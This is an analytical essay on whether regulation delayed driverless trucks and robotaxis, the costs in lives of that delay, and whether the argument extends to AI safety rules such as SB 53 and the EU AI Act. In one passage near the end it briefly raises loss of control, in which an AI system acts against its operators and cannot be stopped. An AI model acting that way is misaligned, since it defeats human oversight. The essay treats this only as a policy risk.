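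California's exclusion could therefore have kept out a working driverless truck for at most about one of the eight years it lasted. Even that is probably too high, because Aurora started on a single route in Texas and would have needed time to prepare for others. PlusAI, another developer, did not plan to launch commercially until 2027, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*.

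A stronger complaint is that the law held back learning. Car companies could test in California with a safety driver throughout this period, but truck companies could not, so the law prevented driving that would have improved the software. Many of the truck developers are based in California and had to test far from most of their engineers. They could still learn freeway driving in Texas, where much of the testing took place, but they could not learn there how to handle California's own roads, including its mountain passes and the traffic around its ports.

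The rule also cut short driverless routes that start in other states. Driverless trucks save the most time on long journeys, such as Texas to California, because they don't need the rest stops that federal limits on working hours require of human drivers. If California is closed to driverless trucks, a human has to take over before the border.

FreightWaves attributes the lack of driverless trucks partly to union pressure. In 2023 and 2024 California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills that would have required a human driver in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. But the exclusion came from the DMV, as part of rules that the California State Assembly describes as focused on safety. A loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car and does more damage in a crash, so it was reasonable for the DMV to start with cars.

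California's delay in writing rules for trucks was less reasonable. Earl Adams, a PlusAI executive and former chief counsel of the federal trucking regulator, said Californian officials told him in 2021 that they knew they would need such rules. They published a first draft in August 2024 and finished 20 months later. If they had started drafting in 2021 and worked at the same speed, the rules would have been ready well before Aurora was. Adams was generous about the delay and called "ban" a strong term, though PlusAI will need permits from the same officials.

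Companies can now satisfy the rules by driving, and each needs a million test miles, 200,000 of them in California. Ten trucks each covering 500 miles a day would finish the California miles in about 40 days, not counting the DMV's reviews. However well the trucks drive, they still can't carry some loads, including hazardous materials, bulk liquids and household removals. They must also avoid most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the roads are on a direct route between freight sites.

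A human-driver law also remains a threat. Newsom's final term is almost over, and Lee warned in 2025 that the next governor might be more receptive to the Teamsters.

### Cars without a brake pedal

Federal safety standards apply in every state, and some describe parts that a driverless car doesn't need. One standard requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". Others deal with mirrors and with turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. A car with no pedals breaks the braking rule even if it has never crashed, and an ordinary car with terrible self-driving software can comply with all of these standards.

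These standards therefore restrict the vehicle's design, not its driving software. They can make a fleet more expensive or less pleasant to ride in, but no less able to drive itself. The Cybercab runs a version of the software that Tesla also uses in its Model Y, which has a steering wheel. If NHTSA ordered every Cybercab off the road, Tesla could keep carrying passengers in Texas in driverless Model Ys. It would lose the savings from a smaller, simpler car, which Elon Musk said in 2024 would sell for less than $30,000. Zoox would lose more from a similar order, because it has built its whole service around a cabin in which passengers sit facing each other.

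A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but may then deploy only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. If each car lasted five years and NHTSA kept renewing the exemption, the fleet would level off at 12,500. That is nearly three times as many cars as Waymo had in November 2026, though very few for a carmaker. A bill the House passed in 2017 would have allowed many more.

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption by certifying that its car met the standards, but NHTSA investigated and Zoox withdrew the claim. About a year later, in July 2026, it received an exemption for commercial service, according to *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service* (Roy, 2026). By mid-September it was carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas, so the cars must have been nearly ready when the approval came. Federal law probably delayed Zoox's paid service, perhaps by most of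 that year. The annual limit made no difference, because Zoox had only about 50 cars in the city that summer.

Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, a route that had failed for Zoox. It told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard and put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts Tesla's approach with Zoox's petition. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the car.

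Tesla could argue that a rule about how a driver operates the brakes does not apply to a car without a driver. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Reuters that no reasonable interpretation would let the Cybercab comply. Three former senior NHTSA officials thought the dispute could go to court, and one of them noted that the agency has not always won such cases. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, predicted that Tesla might flood the market with Cybercabs while regulators spent years resolving the dispute.

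On September 10 NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath. One was whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, which could conflict with a ban on disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight extra weeks, got about four, and marked its entire reply confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). ntv's *US-Behörde knöpft sich Teslas Robotaxis vor* (2026), a German report from mid-September, warned that the company faced heavy fines. In early November the audit was still unresolved, and Tesla was still adding cars.

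So far, the federal standards have delayed Zoox, which backed down, but not Tesla, which pressed ahead. Tesla might have avoided the conflict with little disruption to its plans. Musk unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, almost two years before it entered service. If Tesla had requested an exemption at the unveiling and waited about as long as Zoox did, it could have had one before the cars entered service. An exemption covers 2,500 cars a year, and the 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas register at the end of November would have used less than half of that. The limit would start to matter in 2027 if Musk increases production as fast as he has promised, and an engineering chief planning for that might well prefer a legal fight to the limit.

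NHTSA itself wants to change the standards and has begun eight revisions over the past year, including ones on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The existing standards remain in force until it finishes. The agency needs some time, because just dropping the foot-brake requirement would leave questions open, such as how a passenger or a firefighter should stop the car. But driverless cars have been on public roads for years, and the agency could have begun sooner.

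### How much of the country these laws close off

Federal standards do not bar an ordinary car with driverless software from any city. Some places keep these cars out by requiring a human driver or by giving driverless companies no legal way to operate. Three such places, New York State, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C., had 27.9 million residents at the 2020 census, or 8.4 percent of the U.S. population.

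| Place | Residents in 2020 | Share of the US | Could a company have served it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 8.8 million | 2.7% | Plausibly, outside snowy weather, but nobody has tested there without a driver |
| The rest of New York State | 11.4 million | 3.4% | In part, and mostly not in winter |
| Massachusetts | 7.0 million | 2.1% | Not through the winter |
| Washington, D.C. | 0.7 million | 0.2% | Probably |

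The total is a minimum, because officials in some states without a statute might also turn a company away. It also understates the commercial loss, because people in New York City take taxis far more often than most Americans. If they took five times as many rides per person as everyone else, the city would make up about 12 percent of the national taxi market, and all the places in the table together would make up about 17 percent.

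New York City and Washington are the two places where a company had the best chance of running a service for most of the year. They hold about 3 percent of the population and, on the same assumption, about 12 percent of the taxi market. No company had run a paid driverless service in a dense American city before June 2022, when Cruise got permission to charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. So although New York's law is much older, it cannot have kept out a working robotaxi service for more than about four and a half years.

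Many more Americans lack driverless taxis for other reasons. The eight states where Waymo operates have about 124 million residents. Even if its service areas covered 40 million of them, probably a generous estimate, the other 84 million would lack the service despite living in states that allow it. That is three times as many people as live in all the places in the table. In February 2026 Waymo was aiming for more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). By November it had reached a little over half of that. Permission to operate in New York would have given Waymo a huge new market, but most of the shortfall must have another cause, because it still had plenty of people to reach in states that already allowed its cars.

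## Does waiting for safer cars cost lives?

If a driverless car hurts fewer people than the drivers it replaces, a rule that keeps it off the road means that some people die in crashes the car would have avoided. Critics of regulation base their moral case on this, arguing that an official who delays a safer car by a month is partly responsible for a month of avoidable deaths, even though nobody can name the victims. That is true only if the car was already safer and was ready to drive where the rule stopped it.

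After studying Waymo's data, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times in December 2025 that there is "a public health imperative" to expand driverless cars quickly. In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *A Bum Steer*, he compares the cars to a treatment that works so well that researchers end its trial early because giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. Schneier remarks in *AI vs. Human Drivers* that the essay sounded as if Waymo had paid for it.

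In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter with 18 other clinicians, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). It asks states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that follow the evidence, and it opposes efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Washington State and Washington, D.C. Slotkin says neither he nor Topol is paid for this or has a financial interest in a driverless-car company. Their main evidence is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees that found 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 56.7 million miles. The letter also asks for stricter federal reporting by every company.

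The comparison with a medical trial is limited. Trials assign patients at random, whereas Waymo chose its own cities and streets. After a successful trial, regulators also approve only the drug tested, not every drug for the same disease. Slotkin's evidence supports letting Waymo expand, but it is no reason to approve Tesla or Zoox.

### What a year of delay costs

The cost of delay in lives is a product of three numbers:

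deaths avoided a year = human miles replaced × human death rate × proportional reduction

Suppose driverless cars replaced 33 billion miles of human driving a year, about 1 percent of the American total. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had 396 deaths over that distance. If the cars cut the death rate by 80 percent, they would avoid about 317 deaths a year, or 26 a month. The result depends heavily on the last number, which nobody has measured:

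| The cars' death rate compared with human drivers' | Effect on deaths each year |
|---|---|
| 80% lower | 317 fewer |
| 20% lower | 79 fewer |
| The same | None |
| 20% higher | 79 more |

Human driving has also become safer. The American death rate fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025 (NHTSA, 2026) and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). At the latest rate, the figure of 317 falls to 269.

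The example also assumes a fleet that doesn't exist. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, covering 33 billion miles would take 660,000 cars, and Waymo had 4,488 in November 2026. Even if it doubled its fleet every year, it would need about seven years to reach that size. The delays that actual rules can cause today are much smaller. The next table uses the 2025 death rate, the assumed 80 percent reduction, and the gap between the injury-crash rates of Waymo and human drivers in the cities where Waymo now operates. The fleet sizes for San Diego and New York are invented.

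| Cars kept off the road | Miles not driven | Deaths not avoided | Injury crashes not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in San Diego for two months | 0.8 million | 0.007 | 3 |
| 1,000 in New York City for a year | 50 million | 0.4 | 155 |
| Waymo's whole fleet for a year | 224 million | 2 | 700 |

California's second permit can have delayed San Diego's service by two months at most. These figures assume that the cars would have stood idle during the delay. If Waymo sent them to another city instead, most of the loss would disappear.

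For now, the public-health case is much stronger for injuries than for deaths. An extra 155 injury crashes a year is a real harm to New York, even if legislators decide that protecting drivers' jobs justifies it.

### "The Enemy of Good"

A delay could cause far more deaths than this if it also held back everything that came afterwards. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to count those later deaths in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. It compares three policies, which allow consumers to use automated cars once the cars are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver.

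The report doesn't forecast how the technology will develop. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that users supply their own assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much extra travel they cause, and how safe ordinary cars become. The model then calculates deaths each year with and without automated cars. The two researchers ran it for 500 different futures, and RAND describes two of them in detail:

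| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| First cars on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10 percent policy saved more lives in every future examined over the long term, and in nearly all of them over the short term.

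A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 37,000 people a year would die without automated cars, and that the cars' share of driving and their safety both rise linearly between RAND's dates. The early launch then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and the late launch about 400,000. RAND's totals are higher, partly because it assumes travel grows, but the ratio is almost the same. Only 7 percent of the lives saved by the early launch are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Nearly all the rest are saved because many excellent cars are on the road decades sooner.

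The safety of the first cars therefore hardly affects the total. If they started out 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers and still became 90 percent safer by 2035, the number of lives saved by launching early would fall by less than 1 percent. Kalra and Groves did not propose releasing such cars, but the arithmetic seems to allow it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to this kind of reasoning because it exposes people on the road today to extra danger for the benefit of people in the future. That benefit is also uncertain.

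The model's result depends on the assumption that cars need wide use to become very safe. If engineers could make them 90 percent safer by 2025 using small test fleets, waiting would lead to few additional deaths. Kalra and Groves thought large improvements before deployment would be slow and difficult.

### What has happened since

Waymo's record partly contradicts them. In an earlier study with Swiss Re, covering just 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Its present fleet drives less than 0.01 percent of American miles. So one company's cars became much safer than the average driver without wide use and long before 2040. But Waymo needed driverless service to discover some faults, such as its cars' trouble with school buses, which supports RAND's view that cars improve by driving.

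RAND's early launch never happened either, because nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. American road deaths have since fallen from 39,254 in 2024 to 36,640 in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA*, and there were far too few robotaxis to have caused the drop. The decline of about 2,600 deaths is about eight times the 317 in the example.

The model is still useful for showing what the dispute is about. The late launch comes 20 years after the early one and saves 520,000 fewer lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Parking Waymo's whole current fleet for a year would lead to about two more deaths. The 26,000 figure applies if a rule delays the entire spread of the technology by a year, and the smaller one applies if the rule only idles today's cars.

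Most American rules on driverless cars are closer to the second case. New York's law did not stop Waymo from improving its software in Phoenix, though the law will do more harm once driverless cars are no longer scarce. A national ban in 2018 would have been closer to the first case, because it would have prevented Waymo from opening its Phoenix service.

### Do fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

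Advocates' best data are about injuries, though they often speak of saving lives. In their first 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed him.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who divided Waymo's miles by its fatal crashes. He found one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive 80 million miles per death. Waymo's rate is higher, but the two are not directly comparable because Waymo's counts vehicles in fatal crashes and the national rate counts deaths, and one death often involves several vehicles.

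The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* corrects for this. (Its author discloses that her wife works at Google, Waymo's sister company.) Human-driven cars are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so they would have been in 2.3 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, compared with Waymo's two. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. By that method, Waymo has had 0.47 deaths, and human drivers would have had about 1.6 over the same distance. Two crashes are too few to support either side.

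Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than human drivers (Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*). He assumed 50,000 rides a week, and Waymo now gives ten times as many, so the same test would take about two years. He has since told Zipper that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. At 224 million miles a year, Waymo would reach that in about 2034, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

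A legislature doesn't have to wait until then. The Argument is right that governments often act on weaker evidence than a large fall in serious injuries. But putting 80 percent into the formula as if it were a measured fall in deaths would be a mistake. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan notes that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Koopman and Widen report that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. Replacing 1 percent of driving on city streets could save far fewer lives than replacing 1 percent on rural highways, where no robotaxi company has a comparable record.

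Another complication is that about half of Waymo's Californian miles are driven without passengers, when there is nobody in the car to hurt. Koopman would therefore expect a robotaxi's occupants to suffer only a third as much harm as those of an ordinary taxi, even if it drove no better. Waymo answers that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag, which can happen in an empty car, have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer, but empty miles could still lower the injury figures slightly.

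Some evidence suggests that the crash figures understate the long-term benefit. According to The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, the newsletter Understanding AI reads every report of a serious Waymo crash. Of the 30 to 40 in each six-month period, it judged Waymo at fault in only one or two. If other drivers cause most of Waymo's crashes, each Waymo should crash less as more of the cars around it become driverless. But Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns against relying too heavily on blame, because a car may have been able to avoid a crash that somebody else started.

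### Do robotaxis replace human driving?

The formula counts only the human miles that driverless cars replace. If a person who used to drive five miles to work takes a robotaxi instead, the car may also drive five miles empty to reach its next passenger. If its risk per mile is 80 percent lower, the ten miles carry 40 percent of the original risk, so the reduction in risk falls from 80 percent to 60 percent. If its risk per mile is only 20 percent lower, the same ten miles carry 160 percent of the original risk, and the switch makes the roads more dangerous. Ordinary taxis also drive empty between passengers, so this problem largely disappears when a robotaxi replaces one of them.

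People may also travel more if rides are cheap and pleasant. Zipper calculates that if driverless cars were 20 percent safer but increased total driving by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. This understates the company's case, because with an 80 percent lower risk per mile, each human mile would have to be replaced by more than five Waymo miles before crashes increased.

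Neither calculation covers a passenger who would otherwise have taken the train or not travelled at all. Every such ride adds some risk, however well the car drives, so Koopman wants to judge the cars by deaths per person rather than per mile. But a blind man who can finally visit his friends also increases the miles driven, and it would be strange to count his trip only as added risk.

The answer also depends on how safe the replaced drivers are. One report concluded that robotaxis in New York could be less safe than the city's for-hire drivers, but the transport writer Andrew Miller says this is simply wrong. According to Waymo, no public data allow a good comparison with professional drivers, so the dispute is hard to settle.

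Zipper also argues that speed limiters, safer streets and better public transport could save lives more cheaply. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying, and neither has robotaxis. But a city can build safer crossings and also allow Waymo, which pays for its own cars. Zipper's better point is that politicians may use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular measures.

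### A lower total can hide a new danger

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but he considers this only a minimum. He imagines a country in which every car is automated and road deaths have fallen from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He thinks the public would reject this result, and with good reason.

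The example is deliberately extreme. It shows that officials should demand a repair, or keep the cars away from schools until the company has one, but not that the country should go back to human drivers, which would kill 30,000 more people a year. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen even more than its injury crashes overall, so its figures show no general shift of danger to people on foot. But Koopman's list of warning signs includes entering closed construction areas, which Waymo's cars have done.

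He sees no reason to hold back an imperfect car once it meets several minimum requirements, such as obeying traffic law and not increasing the danger to any particular group. He and Slotkin disagree mainly about whether to restrict a car that has a known fault but a good overall record. A narrow restriction, such as California's freeway order, largely satisfies both, because the cars keep driving on the streets where they have done well.

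### Would a bad crash set everyone back?

Launching driverless cars too soon could lead to more deaths even if they are slightly safer than human drivers. Kalra believed a public backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, so she thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

Launching driverless cars two years early gains nothing if it adds a 20 percent chance of a ten-year setback, because the expected delay is also two years. Nobody knows the real probability, however, and there is little evidence on public trust.

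Surveys suggest that people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. If Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes applied to every kind of harm, its cars would be between five and six times as safe. Koopman also cites an early 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, in which most people were still afraid of the technology. Neither result shows how much a particular crash changes people's minds.

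The aftermath of the worst crashes is more informative, though only indirect evidence about trust. An Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and Waymo opened its public service in the same state two years later. Cruise lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and it eventually closed. But California approved Waymo's expansion within five months of that crash, and Waymo's weekly rides have grown to more than half a million. In both cases the setback fell mostly on the company responsible, and the rest of the industry kept going.

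Waymo might have grown even faster without those crashes, and its passengers already trust it enough to get in. Pedestrians and legislators may react differently. Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on autonomous vehicles, according to Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, which opposes a ban. A reader of Miller's newsletter, Changing Lanes, worries that carelessness about safety would strengthen the case of such opponents, while another thinks years of paperwork would cause many deaths.

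The danger of a backlash is a good reason to hold back cars with a poor or unknown record, since they would save few lives and could damage trust in better ones. It is a much weaker reason to hold back Waymo's cars on ordinary streets, where every month of delay means more injuries.

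## Does the argument carry over to safety rules for other AI?

Opponents of rules on AI as a whole make much the same moral argument as the doctors who want Waymo to expand. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists car crashes among the common causes of death that AI could fix. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them was blocked.

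David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is more concerned with who gains from the rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening politicians into passing rules that would burden its smaller rivals. If true, that would be a reason to oppose the rules even if they delayed nothing useful.

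The R Street Institute, which blamed regulation for holding back driverless cars, takes a similar view of AI. Its 2025 article *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* supported a federal pause on state AI laws because of a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws". Most of these were bills that legislators had introduced, and few such bills become law. The Senate rejected the pause by 99 votes to 1.

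Someone who uses driverless cars as evidence against AI safety rules relies on four premises:

1. Safety rules delay the deployment of AI.
2. The AI they delay would have done good.
3. The good lost through the delay is greater than the harm the rules prevent.
4. What holds for driverless cars holds for AI in general.

The history of driverless cars only partly supports the claim that rules cause delay, because for years most of the rules didn't block any car that worked. But this is weak evidence that AI rules would cause little delay, since AI software is often ready much sooner. A company that has trained a language model can often sell it within weeks. If a rule made it wait three months, the public would probably get the model about three months later. Delay could therefore be a bigger problem for AI software than it was for cars.

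### Slow adoption without a ban

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from driverless cars in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects take decades to spread through an economy. They expect it to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because developers can't foresee every situation in which people will use it.

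One of their examples is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In the tests, it was therefore partly identifying patients whose doctors already suspected the condition. A hospital that discovers this has good reason to be wary of the next such tool, regardless of the law.

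Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. Other uses of AI spread slowly too, because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but safety rules were not the reason it was so low at the time.

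They compare four companies to argue that safety is also good for business. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and lost their robotaxi businesses. Tesla was facing lawsuits and investigations when they wrote. They think regulation played "a small but helpful role", mainly because a company that behaved badly could lose its licence.

Four companies are too few to prove this, and Waymo also had Alphabet's money. Tesla has since opened driverless services in seven cities, so an aggressive company can still do well, at least for a while. The paper's description of American regulation as light-touch fits Texas but not New York. The paper also accepts credible worries about "runaway bureaucracy" in existing rules for high-risk AI. But the main inference is sound. If a hospital would have waited for better evidence anyway, a rule requiring that evidence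 adds little delay.

This inference holds only where the people who decide to use an AI system bear the consequences of its failures. A robotaxi company whose car injures someone faces a lawsuit, bad publicity and perhaps a suspension. If a criminal uses a language model to break into a hospital's computers, the model's developer may lose nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem and point out that makers of steamboats, clothes and meat products competed by neglecting safety while other people suffered the consequences of accidents, until regulation stopped them. They conclude that where AI has serious consequences, "we can and must regulate" it, sector by sector, but they oppose drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence.

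### Where cars are a poor guide

Most AI software needs no permit. A company can release a chatbot across the United States without official approval, whereas a robotaxi company in California needs approval from two agencies. Counting the days spent waiting for permission would therefore give zero for most AI products. Complaints about AI rules are mostly about rules that legislators have proposed, or about companies being discouraged by rules they expect.

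The harms are also harder to count. A car crash happens in one place, somebody reports it, and analysts can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. Misuse of an AI model may happen months after its release, on another continent, without anyone tracing it to the model. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, might be so serious that waiting to learn from the first case would be unacceptable.

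Rare disasters make it very uncertain whether a safety review would save more lives than it loses. Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives a year by improving medical care, and a safety review delays it by three months, so 250 people die whom the model would have saved. If the review also removes a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses the model to kill ten million people, it saves 1,000 lives on average, which is well worth the delay. If that chance is only 1 in 100,000, the review saves 100 lives on average, fewer than the 250 lost to the delay.

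No safety record could show which of these two probabilities is right. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars implies that it would take about 30,000 releases without a disaster to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of one was below 1 in 10,000 per release. So Andreessen can't support his claim by pointing to the absence of disasters so far, and for the same reason a regulator can't prove that a review was worthwhile. Tests of whether a model can help with dangerous tasks are more informative, because they don't require waiting for a disaster.

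Mistakes are also harder to reverse once an AI company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because people can keep their copies and run them indefinitely. By contrast, Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in 13 days, and an AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers even faster.

Good performance is easier to define for driving than for an AI agent that handles a company's correspondence, accounts and software. The driving task stays broadly the same, and human drivers provide a benchmark. The agent has no equivalent of crashes per million miles. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4's reported score in the top tenth on the American bar exam was very little evidence of whether it could practise law. They also describe an early Bing chatbot that behaved strangely in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone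 to talk to it for that long.

Some AI is still easier to test than a car. A developer can run thousands of old medical cases through an AI system that prescribes drugs in an afternoon, without putting a patient at risk. Narrow software for tasks with a clear right answer may need less caution than a robotaxi, while a general agent with internet access may need more.

### What the rules require

Arguments about "AI regulation" tend to lump together rules that have very different effects on release dates:

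| Type of rule | Example | Before release or use | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and risk assessment | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, EU duties for general-purpose models | Assess risks and publish or file documents | Short, if the company already tests its models |
| Assessment of a particular use | EU rules for high-risk systems | Show that the system meets set requirements | Possibly months |
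| Waiting period | Dario Amodei's proposal of November 2026 | Wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one | 60 to 90 days |
| Professional licence | Laws on who may prescribe drugs | Employ a licensed human, or obtain a waiver | No limit |

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. No official has to approve the model. The thresholds exempt nearly all start-ups, so Sacks's complaint about damage to them is weak against this law. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor and legislature agreed to amend it, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.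 It takes effect in January 2027, so it has not delayed any release, unless a company held one back in anticipation.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but it also lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models, and those who make the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act is stricter about AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education. Companies must show that these systems meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight before selling them, though they usually do the assessment themselves.

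These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Truck developers in California had a similar problem for years. Companies can't meet unfinished requirements, and the resulting delay doesn't improve safety.

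The United States had no comparable federal law in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that members of Congress were introducing bipartisan proposals to oversee the most advanced models. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined safety rules with limits on state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, wants legislation partly because the government might otherwise use powers not designed for such models and give the company no due process. A company could still face delays without an AI statute, and a clear law could make its position more predictable.

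Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A lab that had developed a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. He also proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

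Unlike a disclosure law, a waiting period is meant to cause delay. Suppose a lab produces a much stronger model every 180 days and can do nothing useful during the wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to between 240 and 270 days, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. The slowdown would be smaller if engineers could use the time for other work. Existing models would remain available throughout, so patients and customers would lose nothing at first.

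The loss would come later, because every subsequent model would be delayed too. This is much closer to RAND's example of delaying a whole technology than to keeping a few robotaxis off the road. Andreessen's objection is therefore strongest against this kind of rule, provided the later models would have been safe. Amodei proposed the wait because he doubts that developers can currently assume their models will be safe.

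### AI products that reached Europe late

Several AI products reached Americans months before they reached people in the European Union. These gaps are the best measured evidence for the complaint that rules slow AI down:

| Product | First offered in the US | First offered in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 21, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 114 days |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months |
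| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 154 days |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 9, 2024 | February 28, 2025 | 81 days |

Law explains at least part of these gaps. In June 2023 Ireland's data protection authority said Google had not given it enough information about how Bard handled personal data, and Google postponed the EU launch. Google added privacy controls and opened the service there a month later. Because Bard didn't reach most of the world until May 10, European law can account for at most about 64 of the 114 days. Meta blamed the long wait for its assistant on Europe's complex regulatory system, and the Irish authority had objected to Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts.

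Apple attributed its delay in bringing Apple Intelligence to iPhones in the EU to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can require large companies to open their products to rivals. There is unusually good evidence that this was at least partly true. In autumn 2024, Europeans could use Apple Intelligence in American English on a Mac but not on an iPhone, and the competition rules at issue covered the iPhone but not the Mac. But Apple didn't offer the system in French, German, Italian or Spanish anywhere until March 31, 2025, so many Europeans would have had little use for it before then.

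Sora's delay is harder to explain, because OpenAI also kept it out of Britain and Switzerland, which aren't bound by EU law, until the end of February. The company may have been checking several countries' laws, or it may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone at once.

None of these cases shows that AI safety rules caused a delay. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, after all four products had arrived. Google and Meta ran into privacy law, and Apple into competition law. Companies may have been cautious because they expected the AI Act, but they cited other laws.

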